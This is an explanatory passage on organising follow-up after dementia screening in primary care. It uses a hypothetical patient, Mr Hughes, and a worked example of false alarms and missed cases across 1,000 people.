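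The report should also name the person who will deal with it. For Mr Hughes, this might be a nurse at his practice, with a colleague to cover holidays and a time limit for replying. *Patient and Care Partner Reactions to a Primary Care Brain Health Visit* (Hsu, Greenwood-Hickman and colleagues, 2025) describes an American trial of dementia screening in which an algorithm identified people at high risk and staff invited them to a "brain health" visit. The patient and the doctor received the findings and recommendations for follow-up only after this visit.

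The practice and Mr Hughes should agree on the next step before he makes the first recording. The nurse could first phone to ask about his mood, sleep, hearing and medicines, then arrange a second test if none of these explained the change. In the example of 1,000 people, a second test with the same accuracy would reduce the false alarms from 180 to 36, if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. It would also miss 16 of the 80 impaired people the first test caught. But limited schooling or poor English could cause errors in both tests, so the nurse should ask about those too.

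People with reassuring results also need a next step. In the same example, the first test does not flag 740 people, 20 of whom are impaired. If Mr Hughes's score is steady but his wife has noticed he no longer pays the bills, the practice should still offer him an appointment.
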